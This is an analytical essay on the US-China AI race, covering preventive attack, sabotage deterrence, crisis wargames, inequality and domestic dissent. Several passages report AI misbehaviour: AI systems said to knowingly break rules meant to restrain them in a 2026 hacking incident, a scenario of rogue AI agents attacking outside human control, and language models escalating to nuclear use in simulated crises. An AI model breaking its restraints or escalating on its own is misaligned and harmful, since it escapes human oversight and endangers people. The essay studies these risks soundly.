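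Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that strong safety efforts frequently failed because the state that was behind in the race attacked to avoid "the lock in of hegemony and the values of an adversary". The attackers were not worried that the AI would malfunction, so this is the closest thing to direct support for the claim that fear of a rival's values could lead to war.

But the quotation also names hegemony, or dominance, as a motive, and a player who feared domination by anyone would also have attacked. The facilitators report that in the games, AI built by a victorious China spread Chinese values and AI built by a victorious United States spread Western ones. They also narrated these results, so players may have feared lock-in partly because the game's story made it likely.

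### Attacking a careless rival

A runner-up in *Intelligence Rising* was sometimes motivated instead by a belief that the leader was careless. If an American company neglected safety and the Chinese government took the danger more seriously, China might attack to protect itself from an accident. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this motive was most common for China when two American companies racing each other ignored or played down safety.

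The players had good reason to be afraid. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay deployment, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so. Yet many players worked on AI risks or were training to, and had talked about safety while playing the role of companies.

This disagreement is about how much danger is acceptable, and two democracies could have it too. It also doesn't match the usual American account of the two countries' values, since players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States. Making AI safer removes this reason for attack but can strengthen the fear of lock-in, because a state can use AI to dominate others only if it can control the AI.

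### What the game can and cannot establish

Nobody knows how often fear of a rival's values led to an attack in these games. Facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many attacks occurred. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons.

The players were also unlike the leaders they represented. Twenty-seven games took place in Britain and the rest of Europe, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and eight fully online. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many were already interested in AI risk. They were more comfortable playing Western governments than China's. Even Americans who had played a Democratic president found it hard to switch to a Republican one, so how these players portrayed Xi Jinping is weak evidence of what he would do.

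The rules also encouraged rivalry. Each team had its own victory conditions and could win by accumulating power, which made the game implicitly zero-sum. Most importantly, the game had no control group. To separate the effect of a rival's values from the effect of its power, the facilitators would have needed to run many games in which the United States raced a democracy as strong as China, and compare how often the losing side attacked in those games and in games against China. If attacks were equally common, fear of domination would be enough to explain them.

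The game is better evidence about which situations are dangerous. For instance, the facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilizing than building up armies, possibly because players could hide a cyber buildup. The facilitators also became much more worried about war between real states over AI, and came to see agreements that protect each government's independence as critical.

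### Newer exercises for American officials

In 2025 RAND, an American research organization that often works for the US government, published a series of exercises in which participants advise the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have already built AGI and wanted government support.

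The participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected one favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

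The participants disagreed about what to do because they held different beliefs about the technology and about which danger was worse. A difference in the rival's values cannot explain the disagreement, because they all faced the same Chinese Communist Party. The exercise is incomplete evidence, though, because nobody played the Chinese government and the scenario never replaced China with a democratic rival. Fear of Beijing's values may have been part of why some participants thought losing would be so bad.

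### How likely a preventive attack is

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to estimate the danger without a game. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

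Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from the later version in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, treats it as a warning about what leaders may come to believe):

- the size, speed and permanence of the expected shift in power;
- how well an attack would work;
- what an attack would cost;
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

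Values bear mainly on the last of these, because a government that thinks its rival is committed to its destruction will see little point in waiting. The other three concern technology and military strength. According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

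Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is nearly the reverse of *Intelligence Rising*, where the runner-up usually attacked. The calculation above suggests that a monopolist might be more dangerous because better AI could make its attack more likely to succeed and the response weaker, which raises *r* and lowers *K*. A runner-up would be attacking a stronger state.

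If the state that already has AGI is the more likely attacker, fear of living under a rival's values is not the most likely cause of an attack, because that state is in much less danger of having to do so. It might still fear what a hostile government would do after catching up. But it would also want to keep its advantage over any competitor, whatever that competitor's values.

Two governments, one capitalist and one communist, considered a similar attack during the Cold War, but neither carried it out. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. Mao's China was openly revolutionary and much weaker than the United States, but President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if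 the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear programme. The comparison is imperfect because nobody thought a few Chinese bombs would give China permanent control of the world.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing to build superintelligence should expect the race to cause a war. The case assumes that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If so, the United States would have a strong reason to build it before China did, but China would have an equally strong reason to stop the United States by force. Burdette and Demelash's lower estimate of the risk of war could still be right, because leaders may not believe that superintelligence would be decisive, or may judge that an attack would fail.

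### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A well-known American proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. It comes from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each government would know this, so none would make the attempt. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

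The proposal is broadly realist. It doesn't require governments to like or trust each other, and in principle it would work as well between two democracies as between the United States and China. Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja later wrote that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND commentary on the plan. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by a RAND researcher, sums up the main criticisms. It argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes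 too advanced to tolerate.

The missing threshold is a serious weakness. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear missile has exploded, but a new AI model might be a commercial product, a step towards domination, or both. Each government would have to guess the other's threshold. Values could matter here, because a government that expected the worst from its rival would probably set a lower threshold and treat ambiguous signs as proof.

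Supporters of deterrence by sabotage can reply that an attack need not destroy a whole AI industry. Delaying one project for a few months might be enough, and would do much less damage than a war. They can also argue that this kind of deterrent will exist even if nobody wants it, because governments will react if a rival is about to gain permanent control. But a short delay is useful only if the attacker can catch up in that time, and the victim could retaliate with sabotage of its own.

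RAND researchers have proposed making an attack less attractive. In the later version of their work, Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and protecting data centers and building spare ones, so that an attack on a few sites couldn't stop a country's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against a rival's military AI. Their strategy doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

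Making data centres more resilient would reduce the temptation to attack them, but it would also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each side's projects stay vulnerable. A state with well-protected data centres could pursue dominance with less fear of being stopped. Which policy is safer depends on whether the greater danger is a hasty attack or an unchecked attempt to win. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, governments have little reason to increase the danger by threatening it.

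### Accidents that look like attacks

A war could also start without either side wanting one. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI failures may become hard to tell apart from deliberate acts. One country's malfunctioning system could look to the other like a coordinated attack, and a mistaken output could look like an intentional signal. Because AI systems act quickly, officials would have less time to find out what had happened.

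Rendall and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to restrain them. Such an incident might set off an attack. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, Chinese leaders might find it very hard to believe that nobody in the US government had ordered it.

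Distrust affects how people interpret the same evidence. Suppose that a cyberattack has shut down part of a country's power grid, and that the first clues are three times as likely if the shutdown was accidental as if it was deliberate. If two officials both reason correctly, one who initially thought the two explanations equally likely will now put the chance of a deliberate attack at 25 percent, while one who began 90 percent sure it was deliberate will still put the chance at 75 percent.

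More time to investigate could bring the officials' estimates much closer together. If investigators found evidence 30 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, even the suspicious official should lower the estimated chance of an attack to about 23 percent. A crisis that lasts minutes may not leave time for this, so prior suspicion matters more when there is less time to check. Haas argues that ideological differences make misreading more likely, and if he is right, AI could strengthen the effect. But suspicion also has other sources, such as past spying or a dispute over Taiwan.

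In September 1983, when Cold War hostility was near its peak, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The decision depended on the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the system and correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

RAND tested a modern version of the problem in a scenario about a global cyberattack by AI agents outside human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, in which participants again played senior American officials. The participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China, for instance, could make it impossible to get China's help against an AI that threatened both countries. The participants therefore wanted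 better ways to identify the attacker quickly.

A policy of sabotage would make accidents harder to interpret. If both governments announced that they might disable each other's AI projects, an ordinary fault at a data centre would look suspicious. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation overestimating its strength because it doesn't know that a secret cyberattack has compromised its systems.

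### Language models as crisis advisers

Officials short of time may ask AI for advice, and researchers have begun testing that advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which five models from American companies played the leaders of eight invented countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models tended to build up arms even in simulations that began without a conflict.

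People escalate too, so comparing language models with humans is more informative than testing models alone. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional US-China crisis and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

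Newer models still escalate in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three recent American models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Real leaders, by contrast, have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945.

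*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven AI models, including one from China, on 400 expert-written scenarios about subjects such as military escalation and alliances. The Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, recommended significantly more escalation than two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. But so did two other American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model from Meta. A model's nationality was therefore a poor guide to how aggressive its advice would be, although one Chinese model is too small a sample to be conclusive, and all seven models are now obsolete.

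Models often recommended milder actions when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. One possible reason is that their training text contains many accounts of American and British military action abroad. If so, two governments using the same model could get different advice in the same crisis, whatever values its developer had tried to give it.

AI could also help in a crisis, for instance by checking evidence faster than people can or by being less prone to anger and wishful thinking. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that officials may rely on AI too much and that an adversary could manipulate it. Several nuclear powers have said they will keep humans in control of launch decisions, but a weaker state that is falling further behind may still be tempted to automate them, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for retaliating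 after an attack.

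## How the race affects inequality within and between countries

An AI race can do harm without any attack, by moving money, chips and jobs from some people to others. AI would cause some of these shifts without a race. A company in Ohio that replaces its call centre with a chatbot lays off the same people whether or not its government is competing with China. We can attribute an effect to the race only if it would have been smaller, or come later, had neither country feared falling behind.

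Nobody can observe a world without the race, so any estimate of how much it affects inequality is indirect. If inequality changes in the same way in countries that aren't racing, AI itself is the more likely cause. The race is easier to blame when a government cites its rival as the reason for a policy that leaves some people worse off.

### Computing power, money and patents

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where AI chips end up, and Stanford HAI collects figures on investment, models and patents.

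| Measure | United States | China | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | Customs records and estimates of domestic production |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Deals by companies that have raised over $1.5 million |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | A list that Epoch AI's researchers select by hand |
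| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12% of world total | 74% | Records collected by the European Patent Office |

Countries other than the United States and China have almost four-fifths of the world's people but have received only about 18 percent of the computing power. China's share of the computing power is also smaller than its share of the world's people, about 17 percent. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, an essay from Trump's first term, argued that the two countries were together pulling ahead of everyone else. It cited a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that they would capture 70 percent of what AI adds to the world economy by 2030. The United States has since pulled ahead of China as well in chips and private investment.

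The investment figures exaggerate the American lead because they exclude state money. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese government funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Patent counts exaggerate China's lead, since American patents receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents, although inventors everywhere tend to cite their own country's work.

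Ownership is also concentrated within the United States. By Epoch AI's count of chip purchases, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. California received about three-quarters of American private investment in 2025, while more than half of the states received less than $100 million each.

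### Whether rivalry or profit moved the money

Most of this concentration would probably exist without the rivalry with China. In 2025 alone, American private investment in AI was 14 times what the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors mainly want profits, and California was the centre of the technology industry long before US officials worried about Chinese AI.

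The rivalry may have given large companies more political influence, since they can present their own interests as the nation's. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. However, companies now build over 90 percent of notable models, so Congress would have reason to question them even without the rivalry.

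Government spending on chips is easier to attribute to the race. Congress passed the CHIPS Act of 2022, worth $52.7 billion, partly to compete with China, and China's chip and AI funds of 2024 and 2025 total 404 billion yuan. Either government could have spent the money on schools or health care instead. But the American money, spread over five years, is less than 0.2 percent of federal spending. The Chinese money is about 1.4 percent of one year's government spending, and the state may recover some of it because the funds buy shares in companies. Military budgets are far larger, but both countries would have large militaries without AI.

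### Jobs by age and skill

The best data on jobs are American. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month and divided occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could do the work. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. That left young people's employment in the exposed groups about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three.

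Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks in people's place, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly assists them.

AI may be widening the gap between generations, but its effect on overall inequality is less clear. Many jobs exposed to AI, such as software development, pay well, so losing them could narrow the gap between graduates and other workers. The owners of AI companies would gain whether or not that gap narrows.

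Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a pattern but do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, says only that AI may be part of the reason.

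A similar pattern has appeared in Britain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that British companies highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Britain isn't trying to beat China to superintelligence, so AI itself is a likelier cause than the race. The report also cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment.

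There is much less evidence for China. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research from many countries, mentions a 2023 study of which Chinese occupations AI might replace or assist, but that study does not count who has lost work. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), one recruitment platform had almost nine times as many new AI-related job postings in the first seven months of 2026 as a year earlier. This suggests strong demand for specialists, although postings on one site don't measure pay or jobs lost elsewhere. The official unemployment rate among non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18.9 percent in August 2025, but a weak economy and a record number of graduates could explain that without AI.

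### Less time to adjust

The race could affect workers most by making AI arrive sooner. In Gan's model of competing AI companies, the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months with a race and 69 without one. If the transition eliminated 6 million jobs at a steady rate and each worker needed a year to find another, about 4 million people would be out of work at any one time in the fast transition, compared with about 1 million in the slow one. Because about four times as many people would be competing for new jobs at once in the fast transition, their wages would probably fall further.

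These numbers are only illustrative, and rivalry between governments would be responsible for only the part of the speed-up that it caused.

A government racing to develop AI may also weaken legal protections. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws makes the link unusually explicit by describing the United States as being in a race with adversaries. The order criticizes a Colorado law that covers AI used in decisions about hiring, loans and housing. If that law is repealed or struck down, people rejected for jobs by a biased system will have lost a protection, partly so that the United States can develop AI faster. The order's effect on incomes is unknown, and states have continued to act. An Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI by employers took effect in January 2026.

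### China's guidelines and court rulings

China has increased protection for workers while competing in AI. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's summary lists retraining, stronger social security for people in flexible employment, and changes to how income is distributed.

The Chinese text of the guidelines tells officials to manage the scope and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and to assess job risks when reviewing certain AI projects. It also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", during which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that the guidelines also call for full and timely unemployment benefits for those who qualify.

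These measures fit Xi's "common prosperity" campaign. Yicai Global also quotes Wang Song, a lecturer at the Communist Party's Central Party School, on the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output grew but wages stagnated. Wang blames the economic relations around new technology for such periods and wants workers to share in the gains.

The guidelines mostly instruct officials and encourage companies, so a worker probably couldn't win a lawsuit by citing them. They could also preserve inequality between regions. They encourage the richer east to develop the core AI industry, and steer central and western regions towards labelling data and manufacturing devices, which usually pay less. The government is also promoting the technology that threatens workers' jobs. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) describes workers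 as vulnerable because the push to adopt AI comes from top leaders at a time of slow growth.

Court rulings have more immediate force. In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that a Hangzhou court had found it unlawful for a company to dismiss an employee after automating the position. 中国网's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) reports that another worker won double compensation after being dismissed by an employer who said AI had taken over the job.

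Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicized in December 2025, arbitrators decided that a company's choice to adopt AI was not such a change. Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal doubles it. Someone who earned 10,000 yuan a month for five years would receive 100,000 yuan if dismissed unlawfully, instead of 50,000.

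The rulings therefore make it more expensive to replace people with AI but don't forbid it. They also help only people who already have jobs. If Chinese companies respond to AI as American ones seem to, by hiring fewer young people, those most affected will have no contract to enforce. Companies could even become more reluctant to hire them if dismissing workers costs more.

### American taxes, benefits and state laws

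Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, including automation. Federal law generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies giving such notice whether AI or automation was a cause, but the answer gives workers no extra rights. California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

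US federal tax and welfare policy has moved towards greater inequality. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including AI servers, in the year they buy it. It also cuts spending on food aid and on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law as a whole would reduce the resources of the poorest tenth of households by about 3 percent and increase those of the richest tenth by nearly 3 percent. The AI race explains little of this shift, because the law's main purpose was to extend Trump's 2017 tax cuts.

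Trump's AI Action Plan promises a "worker-first" agenda that relies mainly on economic growth and retraining. This fits an American ideal of equal opportunity rather than equal incomes. Neither country's system closely matches its stated values. China's Communist Party is committed to common prosperity, but unemployment insurance covers only about a third of Chinese workers and leaves out many rural migrants. American workers have weak protection against dismissal, but they can form independent unions, which China bans. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after striking for almost five months.

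Both governments want to lead in AI, but only one has told its officials to slow it down where it threatens many jobs. Competition therefore doesn't force a country to abandon its workers, although it gives those who oppose protecting them a convenient argument.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), a statement from the United Nations Development Programme, warns that AI could widen gaps in economic performance, people's capabilities and the quality of government, mainly because countries start from very different positions.

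In 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires, and concluded that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income ones. Poor countries therefore face less disruption at first, but also have fewer jobs that AI could make more productive. In 2025, IMF researchers simulated the world economy using each country's exposure to AI, readiness to use it, and access to data and equipment. They found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They also found that better readiness and access in poor countries would reduce this difference but probably not eliminate it.

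Exposure and readiness depend on a country's industries, schools and electricity supply, which were unequal long before the AI race. More than two billion people still have no internet access. The race mainly affects the third factor, access.

The race can also concentrate research in a few companies. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, estimated in 2025 that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, accounted for 40 percent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. But that figure covers every kind of research, and large companies dominated this spending before the race.

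According to Stanford HAI, adoption of generative AI correlates strongly with income per person. Singapore, at 61 percent, and the United Arab Emirates, at 54 percent, have higher adoption than their incomes would predict, while the United States ranks only 24th, at 28 percent. Estimates depend heavily on the method, and a survey that Stanford HAI also cites found that 56 percent of American adults used generative AI. Even so, a country can lead the race without its people using AI the most.

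UNDP's *Silicon states* links the race to inequality more directly, arguing that a "zero-sum 'AI arms race'" could leave developing countries further behind because they need investment in energy, internet access and skills before they can benefit from AI. This is plausible, but the page doesn't estimate how much of the gap between countries comes from the race.

### Countries that need permission to buy chips

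Export limits are the clearest case of the race itself making access unequal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries while exempting 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The narrower rule of November 2026 covers five countries, including Indonesia. An Indonesian university that wants the best chips to train a model in local languages may now need a licence because of a rivalry that Indonesia is not part of.

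The damage depends on how readily the US government grants chip export licences. It will fall mainly on countries with some money and ambition, since the poorest countries buy few advanced chips whatever the rules are.

Restricting chip sales to China could help buyers in other countries. Companies are investing close to $1 trillion a year in AI, according to Epoch AI, and chip factories can't expand quickly. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule that reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could allow exports of up to one million chips, and examines whether American customers would lose supply. If factories can't make more, selling to China would narrow the gap between the United States and China but leave fewer chips for everyone else, including buyers in countries like Kenya.

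### Cheap models

The best argument that the race reduces inequality is that competition makes AI cheaper and more widely available. Chinese models are often much cheaper than American ones, and a small company abroad can adapt an open-weight model to its own language. A single dominant supplier would have less reason to cut prices or publish its work.

Some of the fall in AI prices probably comes from the rivalry. Chinese developers need to win users from better-known American companies, and giving models away is one way to do it. American chip controls also give them a strong reason to make models that need less computing power. But American companies also compete with each other on price, so AI would have become cheaper even without China.

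Low prices don't ensure that people benefit equally. Stanford HAI describes an early 2026 survey in which researchers asked 2,000 Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average among users was $125, which implies a total benefit of $172 billion a year, but the median was only $11.40. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so a minority of users must be benefiting far more than the rest. People with more education or jobs better suited to AI may well be overrepresented in that minority.

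Free models still need hardware. Small ones run on a laptop, but the best open-weight models need either a cloud service or many expensive chips and reliable electricity, and American companies own most of the large cloud services. Chinese models have therefore reduced inequality in access to software much more than inequality in access to computing power. Free access to these models could also be temporary, since Chinese developers may stop publishing their best ones once they have enough customers, or if Beijing decides the models are too valuable to share.

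## Why conflict might stay contained at home and escalate abroad

People who lose jobs or influence because of AI may turn against the companies that build it or the government that promotes it. Each country has institutions that can keep such disputes from becoming violent, but none of these institutions has authority over a dispute between the two governments. That difference alone could explain why domestic conflict might stay contained while conflict between the two countries escalates.

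A stronger version of the claim is that calm at home contributes to conflict abroad. This could happen if leaders direct discontent at foreigners, censorship silences people who favor restraint, or shared opposition to a rival replaces agreement about policy.

### How China contains disputes over AI

Chinese censors can stop a complaint about AI from growing into a campaign. They tolerate some criticism of officials but quickly suppress posts that could lead to street protests. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in what Chinese chatbots refuse to answer.

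The Party also keeps some control over companies. Chinese law requires private firms to let their Party members form a branch, and state bodies own small stakes in subsidiaries of several large technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, a payments company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. A Chinese AI company that disliked how the army used its models would have good reason to keep quiet.

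When people protest anyway, the government may combine arrests with concessions. In late 2022 police detained people who had demonstrated against strict Covid controls, and within weeks the government dropped most of the controls.

The Chinese government has handled jobs lost to AI more gently. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicized in December 2025, arbitrators sided with the dismissed employee, and courts elsewhere have also ruled for workers. Such rulings compensate one person and warn other employers, but they don't give workers a way to act together. Publicizing the decision told workers that they could win individually, which probably makes protest less attractive.

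It is hard to know how much anger remains, because successful censorship leaves little for outsiders to find. A lack of visible protest against AI in China is therefore weak evidence that people are content.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Americans can fight over AI in public, and in 2026 a company took the military to court. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms ruled out using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion for the events of that winter:

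- In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

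Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon on one of them, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" and finding that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

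This was a dispute about values, on subjects where American politicians like to contrast their country with China. The two sides fought it with contract terms and legal briefs. Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other, and after the second ruling said it was considering a further appeal.

Even if the dispute stays contained at home, it may have consequences abroad. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that insisted on limits on autonomous weapons, and other suppliers now know they could be excluded for the same reason. The American military could therefore enter a conflict with China with fewer restraints. Its own rules, including Directive 3000.09, would still apply, but the Pentagon can rewrite them.

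### Whether leaders divert discontent outward

In a diversionary conflict, leaders start or intensify hostility abroad to draw attention away from trouble at home. The standard example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, three days after a large protest against it in Buenos Aires.

If an AI race widens inequality, leaders may have more discontent to divert. *Diversionary Nationalism* (Solt, 2011) combined data on income inequality with surveys of national feeling from countries around the world over 25 years, and found that people in more unequal countries tended to be more nationalist. Solt considers this powerful support for the theory that states promote nationalism to keep citizens from noticing inequality and organizing against it.

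The surveys measured people's feelings but not what governments did to produce them. *Inequality, Elite Messaging and National Pride* (2014) found that politicians' language became more nationalist as inequality rose, mainly on the right. It also describes a competing explanation, in which people turn to national pride because it gives them status. In that case, inequality could increase pride without any government planning it. Some data sets show no link between inequality and pride, and feeling national pride is very different from supporting an attack.

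Other researchers have tested directly whether governments with trouble at home start more conflicts. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Taylor Fravel (2010) calls two decades of statistical results "mixed and often contradictory". He re-examined Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, which the theory should easily explain. He concluded that threats and bargaining between the states explained both invasions better than unrest at home did.

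Statistical results may differ because the effect of unrest on conflict depends on how much unrest there is. In *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis*, Zhang studied disputes mainly in the Western Hemisphere between 1962 and 2001 and found that countries with moderate unrest were the most likely to start a militarized conflict. Leaders of calm countries have little to divert attention from, and leaders facing a revolt presumably need their soldiers at home. A test for a straight-line relationship can miss this pattern.

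Whether unrest leads to conflict abroad may also depend on who is unhappy. Nicholls and Huth's *When Is Domestic Political Unrest Related to International Conflict?*, which analyzed Japan from 1890 to 1941, found strong support for the idea that leaders turn to conflict abroad when unrest threatens their backing among groups they depend on. In China those groups would include senior Party officials and generals, who are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI.

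Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* argues that Xi faces threats from senior members of the elite, and that he will start international conflicts to build public nationalism that makes him harder to challenge. It suggests that such diversion may account for as much as 40 percent of the conflict China initiates with the United States. This is the strongest evidence for diversion in the Chinese case, but the conflict it measures must consist of acts milder than war, since the two armies have not fought a war since Korea.

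Diversion also needs a receptive public. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* (Alkon and Logan, 2025) surveyed Chinese citizens using multimedia material about two possible sources of discontent, the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. Across hundreds of versions of the analysis, it found no sign that conditions at home changed what people wanted from foreign policy. Leaders might still try diversion in the mistaken belief that it works, and respondents may have hidden their real views. But if Chinese citizens don't become more hawkish when things go badly at home, Xi has less to gain from a crisis abroad than the theory assumes.

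### What China did when it faced unrest

China's record mostly contradicts the theory. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel examined China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China offered substantial compromises in 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the contested land, and it made most of these offers when the government felt threatened at home.

| Trouble at home | Countries to which China offered compromises |
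|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma, Nepal, India |
| Famine after the Great Leap Forward and unrest in Xinjiang, early 1960s | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Soviet Union |
| Cultural Revolution, 1966–69 | None |
| Aftermath of the Tiananmen protests, from 1989 | Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam |
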